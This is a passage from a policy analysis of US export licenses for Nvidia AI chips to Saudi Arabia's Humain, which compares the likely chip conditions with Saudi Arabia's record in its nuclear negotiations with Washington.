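- Humain's 600,000 chips are for sites in both Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), and chips installed in the United States need no export license. If half of them stayed there, the authorization would cover about 12% of the rest.

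On any of these readings, Commerce approved a small part of what Humain said it wanted. The plan was to run for three years, so a license for all of it at the outset would have been unlikely. The authorization was also nearly twice the size of the first phase announced in May, which suggests that Washington was approving what Humain could use fairly soon. AGSI suggests that the United States may instead have kept the allotment small to preserve its leverage, and asks whether the two governments had privately agreed on a longer schedule of exports. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister had signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership that "encompasses the supply of advanced semiconductors," but the public description gives no quantities.

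### Announced, licensed and installed

Reports about Saudi chips often run together plans, permissions and working machines. The main figures are these:

| Date | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 18,000 GB300s for Humain's first phase | Announced |
| November 19, 2025 | Up to 600,000 for Humain over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States | Announced |
| November 19, 2025 | Up to 150,000 in a Riyadh "AI Zone" run by Amazon Web Services | Announced |
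| November 19, 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Authorized, with conditions |
| October 2026 | About 27,000 for Humain, using 84 megawatts | Announced, with most still subject to final agreements |

The Amazon figure reported by TechAfrica News (2025) is more than four times what Commerce authorized for Humain. It is unclear how much it overlaps with Humain's own figure of 600,000. Amazon's chips would presumably need their own license, since they would also go to Riyadh.

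The October 2026 plan is more specific than the earlier ones. EconoTimes, citing the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, describes a first phase of about 6,000 Blackwell chips using 14 megawatts, due to start in the last quarter of 2026. A second phase of about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips would follow in mid-2027 and use 70 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of those 70 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Humain's own cloud business would get the other 20.

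Humain will probably need further approvals soon. The first phase from May 2025 and the October 2026 plan total 45,000 chips, more than the 35,000 authorized. The authorization is also measured in GB300 equivalents, and a Vera Rubin chip is more powerful than a GB300, so each would probably count as more than one. Humain has not said whether the October plan counts toward its earlier targets. If it does, the total is smaller. Commerce may also have approved more chips since 2025.

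The number of chips running in the kingdom is harder to establish than the number authorized, because Humain mostly announces capacity it intends to build. In August 2026, Humain had 100 megawatts under development at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). In October, it was still seeking a contractor for a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

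Two state loans in November give a better idea of the near-term scale. CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) reports that they pay for computing equipment and electricity infrastructure. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), the equipment loan provides up to $293 million for about 25 megawatts of chips, and the other provides up to $373 million for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. In the October plan, a Blackwell chip takes about 2.3 kilowatts of capacity and a Vera Rubin chip about 3.3. At those rates, 25 megawatts would run about 7,500 to 11,000 chips.

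The 35,000 chips that Commerce authorized would need about 80 megawatts at the Blackwell rate. Humain may therefore have been short of powered buildings in late 2026 rather than licenses. If so, American conditions have not yet hindered it much, and BIS will have more leverage from 2027 onward, when the larger sites start to open and Humain needs permission to fill them with chips. The full 600,000 chips would take between 1.4 and 2 gigawatts, and Humain would have to return to BIS many times for more licenses.

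### What is public about the conditions

Commerce made the November 2025 approvals conditional on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements." It said BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance.

That wording indicates that BIS was still discussing the requirements with Humain when Commerce announced the sale, so the authorization may not have let the chips ship immediately. The statement doesn't say what Humain must report, how often, or what happens if it fails to comply. It promises monitoring but doesn't say whether American officials may visit the data centers and count the chips. It doesn't mention Chinese equipment or Chinese customers.

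The White House said the AI memorandum that the two governments signed the day before protects US technology from "foreign influence," which most likely means China. The Biden administration had also discussed limits on Saudi technology ties with China as part of its bargain. The license very likely deals with Chinese access in some way, but the public wording could fit either a ban on Chinese hardware anywhere near the chips or a much milder duty to report who uses them.

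BIS has published more about its conditions for some chip sales to China than Commerce disclosed in its statement about those for Saudi Arabia. Under the China rules, as Pillsbury describes them, a laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips, and total shipments may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. The rules also cover the buyer's physical security and how it screens customers to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips. It is reasonable to guess that a Saudi license covers security and screening too, because they are the obvious ways to keep chips from being stolen or rented to the wrong people. The shipment cap is meant to limit supply to a rival, so there is less reason to expect one in a license for a partner.

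Nvidia may also become stricter on its own. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected the company to honor its Gulf contracts after chief executive Jensen Huang's departure in November 2026, but "probably with more attention to compliance and things like end-use checks."

### Israel and the nuclear talks

The chip approval came one day after the nuclear declaration, during the same visit. Given the timing, one might suspect that Saudi Arabia made concessions on one subject in exchange for American concessions on the other.

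The Commerce statement mentions neither Israel nor the nuclear talks. It justifies the approvals as a way to promote American dominance in AI and says they follow the US partnership agreements with the two countries. The terms it announced are better evidence of whether Washington tied chip sales to either issue. Commerce approved the same number of chips for Humain and G42 under the same published conditions, even though the UAE had recognized Israel and accepted both nuclear conditions, while Saudi Arabia had done neither. If Washington had tied sales to either issue, one would expect the Saudi company to have received fewer chips or received them later.

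The chip sales and the enrichment talks could still have been loosely connected. The chips were part of a visit that both leaders wanted to succeed, and a quarrel over enrichment might well have delayed them. The two governments could also have reached a private understanding. But when Trump demanded in July 2026 that Saudi Arabia recognize Israel, he attached the demand to the nuclear agreement, even though it would have been easier to enforce through chip licenses. BIS could have slowed the next approval without going to Congress or breaking an agreement.

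### The UAE's better terms

The equal treatment of the two Gulf companies lasted less than eight months. On July 10, 2026, BIS put into effect a rule that gives part of the UAE access to advanced chips without a license. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* sets out who benefits:

- UAE government agencies may receive the chips, though state-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify on that basis.
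- Two AI companies based in the UAE may receive them too. They must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to BIS to keep their status.
- Certain AI companies with headquarters in the United States qualify along with their subsidiaries.

Any other company in the UAE still needs a license, but it can ask BIS to add it to the list. BIS will consider the company's record and ability to comply. BIS also intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, a UAE investment company.

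License conditions normally govern how a foreign buyer handles American goods, but this one unusually requires the two AI companies to become American. That presumably makes it easier for American courts and regulators to reach them. The companies also remain subject to separate rules on who may use the chips and for what.

The rule applies only to the UAE. Chip exports to Saudi Arabia still appear to need a license for every buyer, because BIS has kept the requirement for the country groups that brought Saudi Arabia under it in 2023. The UAE escaped the requirement only when BIS moved it to a more favored group. The rule has no provision for Saudi companies to apply for the same list.

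The United States eased exports to the UAE but not to Saudi Arabia. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, connects the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. The rule cites the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as well as its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States and the two countries' AI agreement of May 2025. Saudi Arabia could make a similar case on most of these points. It hosted some American forces during the war, has pledged almost $1 trillion, which is worth less than money already invested, and has its own AI agreement with the United States.

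The rule's other reason, which may matter more, is the UAE's help with export controls. BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive exports, says it works closely with the authorities there to monitor trade, and keeps an export control officer in the country. BIS's main fear is diversion to China, so a partner that can catch smugglers is valuable to it. The rule does not list recognition of Israel or the UAE's nuclear promises among its reasons, so it would be a mistake to describe the better chip terms as a reward for accepting the gold standard, although both may reflect the UAE government's greater willingness to accept American oversight.

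### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

A Chinese company can use American chips by renting computing time at a data center abroad, and until late 2026 American export controls generally allowed this. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Saudi data center could therefore have rented its chips to Chinese customers unless its license forbade it.

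A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if the exporter knows the center will supply a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The rule counts a company as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or Macau, and it treats companies from other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. BIS will decide applications case by case.

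"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A few hundred GB300s, around 1% of what Commerce authorized for Humain, would also reach it. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites that are networked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

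The rule continues to apply after the chips arrive. If a Saudi operator imported 10,000 chips for local customers and a year later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, it would need a new license, even though the chips would not move. Operators must also find out who ultimately owns their customers, since a company registered in Riyadh or Singapore may have a Chinese parent. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

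Data centers that were already selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the November 19 effective date, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions." BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19 and could still revise the details.

The effect on Saudi operators depends mostly on whom they planned to serve. Those with no large Chinese customers will have to do more checks but can otherwise continue as before. Those that hoped to rent capacity to Chinese companies now need permission from Washington, whatever their existing licenses allow. Chinese companies already needed a license to own advanced chips in the kingdom, according to May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Renting was their remaining option, and the new rule restricts that too.

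The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Saudi Arabia was already subject to a license requirement, so its absence from that list doesn't indicate greater trust. American companies can receive chips in those five countries without a license if the exporter files certain reports, but that exception does not appear to extend to Saudi Arabia.

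BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A Saudi company that broke the rule could therefore harm the whole kingdom's access to American chips. This gives Riyadh a reason to supervise its data centers, even though it has not publicly signed any commitment about Chinese customers. The United States did not need Saudi consent for the rule, as it would for a promise not to enrich uranium, because a condition on American chips can take effect as soon as BIS publishes it.

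### The chip bills in Congress

Members of Congress have been trying to take more of this power from the executive branch. By mid-November 2026 they were pushing to include several chip bills in the annual defense authorization act. Hancock reports that the turmoil at Nvidia gave them new arguments for the bills. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for chip export controls in the defense act.

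The bill most likely to affect Saudi buyers is the Chip Security Act. As first introduced in 2025, it would require advanced chips to be equipped with location verification before export, so the seller could tell if chips licensed for Riyadh turned up elsewhere. The AI Overwatch Act, which is mainly about China and other adversaries, would let Congress review and block chip sales to them. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, which Humain doesn't buy.

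Congress had passed none of these bills by mid-November. The president may be the main obstacle, since he can veto the defense act and his administration issues the licenses. Even without new laws, the pressure could affect Saudi Arabia. According to Hancock, Gulf governments worry that the upheaval will make Washington more reluctant to approve further exports. Humain's plans depend on approvals it does not appear to have yet.

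## Which chip conditions the nuclear record suggests Saudi Arabia would accept

Humain will need many more licenses to build what it has announced, and Washington can attach new conditions to each one. The nuclear talks are the longest record of how Riyadh responds to American conditions on sensitive technology. Saudi Arabia refused to give up enrichment permanently or to allow inspections that could extend to undeclared sites anywhere in the kingdom. It accepted a bilateral agreement with controls at particular sites and a joint study that postpones the decision on enrichment. If it bargains over chips in the same way, it will probably accept strict rules inside a data center but resist commitments that are permanent or bind the whole country.

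### Two explanations for the nuclear terms

How far this pattern applies to chips depends on what caused it. Saudi leaders may firmly oppose such conditions, in which case they would refuse similar ones on other technology. Or Washington may have given way because it cared more about goals such as winning reactor contracts, attracting Saudi investment and weakening Riyadh's ties with Beijing. In that case, the 2026 terms show where the Americans stopped pushing, and the Saudis might have conceded more.

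In *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, Ganapathy comes close to the second explanation, suggesting that the prospect of a Chinese-Saudi nuclear partnership may have pushed Washington to act quickly and make an exception, and that Washington probably saw the agreement as leverage to keep the kingdom close. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, lists similar American aims for the Gulf AI partnerships: keeping the region's digital infrastructure on American technology and opening new markets. If those aims weakened the nuclear conditions, they could weaken the chip conditions too.

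The years before 2020 help distinguish between the explanations because Washington was still insisting on limits on enrichment. Riyadh went without American reactors rather than renounce enrichment, and there is no record that it accepted the 2019 offer of a temporary limit. This suggests that its preferences were firm, though an oil exporter could easily wait years for its first reactor.

Saudi Arabia softened its position on inspections when refusing them stood in the way of something it wanted. It gave up its exemption from routine inspections when it needed to fuel its research reactor, and Robert Einhorn heard in 2024 that it would accept the Additional Protocol in a deal that included an enrichment plant. Its refusal to renounce enrichment looks firm, but its refusal of wider inspections may have been negotiable. This suggests that in a chip deal, a lasting limit on training advanced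 models would be harder to obtain than broader access for inspectors.

Chip sales could test the two explanations better than reactor sales did, because Humain loses business when it has to wait. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that it sells all its capacity before installing it. Giving up a large chip order to avoid a condition would be good evidence that Riyadh has a firm preference. If Riyadh instead accepted a chip condition much like one it refused in the nuclear talks, it probably held firm in those talks partly because it had little need for reactors.

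### How chips differ from reactors

Saudi ministers could defend enrichment by citing Article IV of the NPT and saying that Washington was asking them to give up something other members keep. No treaty gives a country a right to buy chips, so the ministers would have to object to chip conditions on grounds of sovereignty or fairness.

The United States also has more control over chips after the first sale, because BIS can withhold the next license. Buyers have to keep coming back because chips have only a short period at peak performance before the next generation arrives, as Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute notes. He estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, and Amin told Martin that Humain was building toward 3 gigawatts. That would take about 1.5 million chips, more than 40 times what Commerce authorized for the company in 2025.

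This leverage has limits, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* pointed out after the May 2025 announcements. The United States could retract or restrict licenses if it thought a Gulf government had broken the terms. The Gulf governments could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. But seizing chips would be less useful than seizing an enrichment plant. The centrifuges could keep producing bomb material for years, while the chips would fall behind newer ones that Washington would presumably stop selling.

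The most important difference is that Washington wanted Riyadh to renounce a future capability, including enriching its own uranium in its own machines, while most chip conditions concern how a buyer uses American goods. Saudi Arabia accepted a similar nuclear condition when it agreed not to enrich American-supplied uranium without consent. Its acceptance of that rule is therefore a better guide to how it would respond to ordinary chip license terms than its long resistance to the gold standard.

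### What the two negotiations share

The crown prince has the final word on both nuclear policy and AI chips. Amin told Martin that he would build faster if "His Royal Highness" asked him to. A condition that the crown prince found humiliating would probably fail, however much Humain's managers wanted the chips.

Riyadh has also compared itself with its neighbors before, as in 2005, when it refused inspections that similar countries could avoid. Approved buyers in the UAE now receive advanced chips without a license. The law firm Covington (2026) lists the American companies that qualify there as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. These companies still have to apply for a license to receive chips in Riyadh. Saudi officials will presumably ask for the same treatment, which gives Washington something to offer.

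Washington bundled issues in both cases. Before the November 2025 approvals, people familiar with the plans told The Japan Times (2025) that under a broader AI accord, the United States would look favorably on a negotiated volume of chip applications. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, the approvals came under bilateral deals with terms against diverting technology to adversary nations. BIS can legally set conditions alone, but the two governments had bargained over the Saudi sales for months. Soliman told Hancock that Humain's and G42's deals rest on agreements between governments, so BIS would risk a diplomatic dispute by suddenly imposing much harsher terms.

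### Chinese chips, clouds and models

Saudi Arabia's bargaining position depends on what it could buy elsewhere. It had four possible reactor suppliers besides the United States, but it appears to have no other supplier of advanced AI chips in large numbers.

Public estimates cited by Just Security put Huawei's expected 2025 output of its two main AI chips at about 400,000, probably less than China needed. The first announced deployment of these chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000. Humain's plan for 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years averages 200,000 a year, half of Huawei's expected 2025 output. Each Huawei chip was also less powerful than Nvidia's latest. China may be making many more by now, but Chinese companies were still renting American chips abroad in 2026, which suggests they did not have enough good Chinese ones.

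Humain also buys from Nvidia's competitors. Fortune (2025) reported a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 megawatts over five years, an agreement with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts and a partnership with the startup Groq. These deals protect Humain if Nvidia raises prices or runs short, but they would not free it from US export controls, because all three companies are American.

Cloud services are easier to replace. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is building its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East with the Saudi operator Mobily, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Tencent Cloud has a license to serve Saudi government and financial customers. It had invested $150 million in the kingdom by September 2026, while Amazon is building $5.3 billion of data centers there, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen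 ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026). James Kynge of Chatham House told Semafor that China sees the Gulf as a place to show that its technology can beat America's. If so, Chinese companies may offer Saudi customers unusually good terms.

China's strongest offer is in AI models. In September 2026 Humain released humain-m3, an Arabic-language model built on MiniMax-M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Liu (2026), in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, reports that humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was further trained on more than a trillion tokens (pieces of text) of Arabic-language material. The state oil company Aramco has spoken publicly about using models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

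Humain presents itself as neutral between the two powers. Amin told Martin that he wanted it to be a "Switzerland for open models," with a marketplace that also draws on Mistral, a French developer. Humain also partners with Reflection AI, an American company. When Martin asked about the US government's temporary withdrawal of access to some American models, Amin said that open-weight models were, for now, his way to guarantee sovereignty. Anyone can download and run these models, so a supplier can't switch off a copy that Humain already has on its own machines.

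Humain relies on American chips, so this neutrality does not extend to hardware. Washington therefore has a great deal of leverage over the hardware Humain installs, but much less over the models it runs.

### Eight possible conditions

No official or named analyst has made the predictions in this table. They are inferences from the nuclear talks and the 2026 agreement.

| Condition | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Predicted Saudi response | Evidence from chip sales |
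|---|---|---|---|
| Site security and reporting | Declarations about covered sites | Accept | Commerce made both a condition of the 2025 approval |
| On-site checks | Short-notice visits to covered sites | Probably accept at named data centers | No public right to visit |
| No Chinese equipment or customers | Preference for qualified suppliers | Accept for particular companies, refuse for the whole country | Humain ruled out Huawei equipment and the training of Chinese frontier models |
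| A share run by US firms | The proposed American-run enrichment plant | Accept, alongside Saudi-run capacity | Amazon and xAI have announced large sites |
| Investment in the United States | The pledge made alongside the November 2025 nuclear declaration | Accept, but deliver slowly | Humain plans American data centers |
| Country-wide inspection | The Additional Protocol | Refuse at first, but perhaps accept for a price | No known request |
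| Lasting limit on training advanced models | The promise never to enrich | Refuse for the country, perhaps accept a reviewable limit on American chips | No known request |
| Recognition of Israel | Trump's demand of July 2026 | Refuse without a path to a Palestinian state | Commerce approved chips without it |

### Security, reporting and visits

Riyadh's acceptance of site security and reporting conditions is the easiest to predict, because it has already accepted a close equivalent, yearly declarations about covered nuclear sites. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* reports that the chip talks addressed where the chips would be stored, who would have access to them, how Humain would deploy them and which network they would join. Those subjects are at least as detailed as the nuclear declarations, and the talks ended in an approval.

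Commerce has not published the requirements. Soliman argued in January 2026 that it should, so that chipmakers and data center operators know what they have to meet. Publication would also let Saudi Arabia and the UAE compare terms. Matching terms could make strict rules easier for Riyadh to accept, but if Humain's were harsher, Riyadh would probably ask for the UAE's.

Saudi Arabia is a little less certain to accept on-site checks. Riyadh agreed to short-notice visits at covered sites, so short notice should not be an obstacle. But the IAEA makes those visits, so they are not direct evidence that Saudi Arabia would let US officials walk through a state-owned data center, particularly one that also serves Saudi ministries.

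If Riyadh objected, Washington could ask for an independent auditor, or for Nvidia to do the checking. Remote monitoring is another possibility. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, the Emirati company's facilities record activity in enough detail to reveal unusual changes in computing load, which might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns. Humain could offer similar monitoring. Washington would still need to confirm that the operator was reporting the readings honestly, so monitoring would reduce visits but probably not replace them.

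### China: the company and the country

The best evidence from actual chip sales concerns China. In October 2025, before the approval, Amin said that Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one not to buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). In September 2026, Semafor reported that Humain had also agreed, in the deal for its export licenses, not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its computers.

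The training ban goes further than the general US policy Covington describes. Under that policy, an exporter may need a license if it knows its chips will train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Humain's reported promise covers Chinese frontier models regardless of their purpose. The promise still allows Humain to use some Chinese technology. Humain offers Chinese open models in its Saudi data centers and builds on one itself.

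Amin's "never" applied only to one company's purchases, so it is not the kind of permanent national promise that Riyadh refused to make about enrichment. The government has not promised to keep Huawei out of the kingdom. Chang reports in *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms as cooperation grows* that Saudi Arabia has signed urban development deals with partners that include Huawei and ByteDance. As with the covered sites, strict rules apply where American technology goes, and few American rules apply elsewhere.

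A country-wide ban on Chinese technology would be much harder to obtain. China is Saudi Arabia's largest trading partner, and the kingdom already widely uses Chinese cloud services and AI models. The nearest nuclear precedent, the exclusive arrangement that Einhorn described in 2024, would have covered only one industry, while a ban on Chinese technology would affect much of the economy.

### American operators and Saudi money

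A rule that reserved some chips for data centers run by American companies would resemble the "black box" enrichment plant, which Riyadh was reportedly open to. Washington would have more confidence in security, and the kingdom would gain jobs, rent and local computing power. There is a close precedent in the UAE, where G42 received limited access to chips under the Biden administration on the condition that Microsoft controlled the hardware, according to The Decoder. G42 could sell Microsoft's services but could not run the machines. It later asked for full access.

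Saudi Arabia already seems comfortable with American operators. Amazon plans its own site in Riyadh, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain for his xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amin told Martin that Humain also builds data centers for large cloud companies that buy their own chips. Requiring American firms to run a fixed share of the chips would therefore match business that Humain already wants.

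The size of Saudi Arabia's share would matter more to Riyadh than the principle of reserving some chips for American companies. According to press reports cited by Just Security, American companies were to receive four-fifths of the UAE's planned 500,000 chips a year and G42 the rest. Riyadh might accept a similar split if its own share grew over time. It would be less likely to accept one that left Humain only renting data center space to American companies, since Humain wants to sell AI services and improve its own models. Humain would find it even harder to accept a demand that it become an American company, which BIS has made of G42, because it exists to give the kingdom its own AI industry.

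Investment in the United States looks like the easiest condition for Riyadh to accept, since it has already pledged almost $1 trillion. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI before SpaceX absorbed it. SpaceDaily reported that Humain has also said it is expanding into data centers in the United States. Humain also plans a venture capital fund that could exceed $10 billion and would have an American office (Martin, 2026, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*).

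These investments could make money for Riyadh, so they are weak evidence that it would make real sacrifices for chips. Afshin Molavi of Johns Hopkins University acknowledged that the total might not reach $1 trillion but said "both sides have skin in the game," according to The American Bazaar. For investment to work as a condition, Washington would have to tie each new license to money already spent.

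### Inspection across the whole country

A right to look for American chips anywhere in Saudi Arabia would resemble the Additional Protocol, and Riyadh would probably refuse it at first for similar reasons. It might object more strongly if the inspectors were American officials instead of the IAEA. But Einhorn's report about the protocol suggests that Riyadh might accept wider access in exchange for something it wants, and license-free chips on the UAE's model would be a valuable offer.

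Washington needs such access less for chips than for uranium. A government could mine uranium and build centrifuges at home, and inspections at covered sites would miss both. Saudi Arabia does not make advanced AI chips, and American exporters know how many they have shipped there, though not how many have been smuggled in. Inspectors counting chips at licensed data centers would notice if many were missing, even if they could not search for them elsewhere. The location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act might then show where the missing chips were.

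Country-wide inspection would be a poor use of American leverage because it would require Riyadh to reverse a position it has held since 2012. Regular chip counts at each site, and a rule that Humain must explain any missing chips before it gets another license, would deal with most of the diversion risk without requiring that reversal.

### Limits on training

A lasting limit on training advanced models is the closest parallel to the enrichment promise, because it would rule out a capability that Saudi Arabia wants but does not yet have. Amin told Martin that Humain had used about 4,000 chips to build its Arabic model Allam, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands, and that frontier models also require researchers with deep expertise. He still hopes to improve Allam to that level and expects Europe and the Middle East to catch up eventually.

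Riyadh refused to renounce enrichment even though it had no power reactor and its uranium ore was poor. It would probably be at least as protective of advanced AI, which matters much more to its economic plans. Limited hardware may not hold it back for long, since the 35,000 chips authorized in 2025 are almost nine times as many as Humain used for Allam, and many of them will be more powerful.

The word "lasting" is probably the main obstacle. A chip license could instead use staged consent, as the nuclear agreement does. It might let Humain train models on American chips up to a set amount of computing, require permission above that, and schedule a review after two years. Such a limit would apply to American hardware and leave Saudi Arabia's other choices open, as did the terms Riyadh accepted in the nuclear case.

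A limit based only on the size of a training run might also miss powerful models, because Humain could download an open one and adapt it with relatively little computing power, much as it did with MiniMax-M3. A broader limit on what Humain's models could do would raise the same objection as the gold standard, because Washington would be telling the kingdom which capabilities it may have.

### Recognition of Israel

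Recognizing Israel is the condition Riyadh is least likely to accept in return for chips alone. Saudi Arabia did not recognize Israel when Biden offered a defense commitment and nuclear cooperation, and it did not respond when Trump demanded recognition in July 2026. Chips are very valuable to Humain, but they do nothing to address the Palestinian issue or Saudi public opinion.

If Trump held up chip licenses to press the demand, Riyadh would probably wait, as it did in the summer of 2026. Waiting would hurt Saudi Arabia more this time, but it would also hurt Nvidia and the American companies planning to use Saudi data centers, and their complaints would reach the White House.

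Ganapathy thinks the nuclear agreement could eventually help persuade the Saudis to recognize Israel if talks on a Palestinian state revive. Chips might help in the same way, by improving a deal that Riyadh already had political reasons to make.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The nuclear talks produced only one agreement. Its 2026 terms were site-specific, bilateral and partly deferred, and a single case cannot show which of those features mattered most to Riyadh. Knowing the outcome also makes a pattern easy to find. The Huawei pledge provides some support because it came from a separate negotiation and has the same form, with strict limits on one buyer and few on the country. But Washington may never have asked for more, in which case the pledge does not show what Riyadh would refuse.

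Different people also handled the nuclear and chip talks. Prince Abdulaziz, the energy minister, spoke for the kingdom on enrichment, and the State and Energy departments negotiated for Washington. According to Al Majalla, the Saudi side of the chip talks included Humain, the communications ministry and the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, while the US side included Commerce and the National Security Council. Humain's managers want to start selling computing power, so they have more reason to compromise than an energy minister defending a national right. Riyadh may therefore be more flexible on chips than the nuclear talks suggest, at least on matters that the crown prince leaves to the company.

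Saudi agreement to a condition would not guarantee compliance. In 2025, Just Security listed basic questions that the Gulf deals left open, including who could use the data centers remotely, what security information Washington would receive and what penalties it could impose. The Commerce Department has since promised to monitor compliance but has not publicly answered those questions. If Washington gave way on enrichment because it wanted contracts and investment, it might also hesitate to punish Humain for breaking a chip rule, especially once American companies depended on its data centers. Humain would have little reason to follow even strict terms if it expected to get its next license anyway.

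### What would count against the pattern

The next large chip approvals, probably from 2027 onward, will be the first good test of the prediction that Riyadh will accept controls at particular sites. If Humain gave up a large order rather than let inspectors into a named data center, that would be evidence against the prediction. A delay would be weak evidence, since the two sides could be arguing over details.

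A Saudi government promise to ban Chinese AI equipment throughout the kingdom would also count against the pattern, because Riyadh would be accepting more than the nuclear record suggests it would. So would a binding promise never to train models above some level, particularly if Riyadh made it in exchange for an ordinary chip license rather than a defense treaty. Either promise would suggest that the Saudis held out on enrichment partly because waiting did them little harm.

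Developments in the nuclear negotiations could also change this assessment. If Saudi Arabia brought the Additional Protocol into force before the joint study ended, without being promised a plant, it would seem much less likely that it refuses country-wide inspection on principle. If it adopted the protocol only in exchange for American consent to enrichment, that would support the view that it was always willing to accept the protocol in return for concessions.
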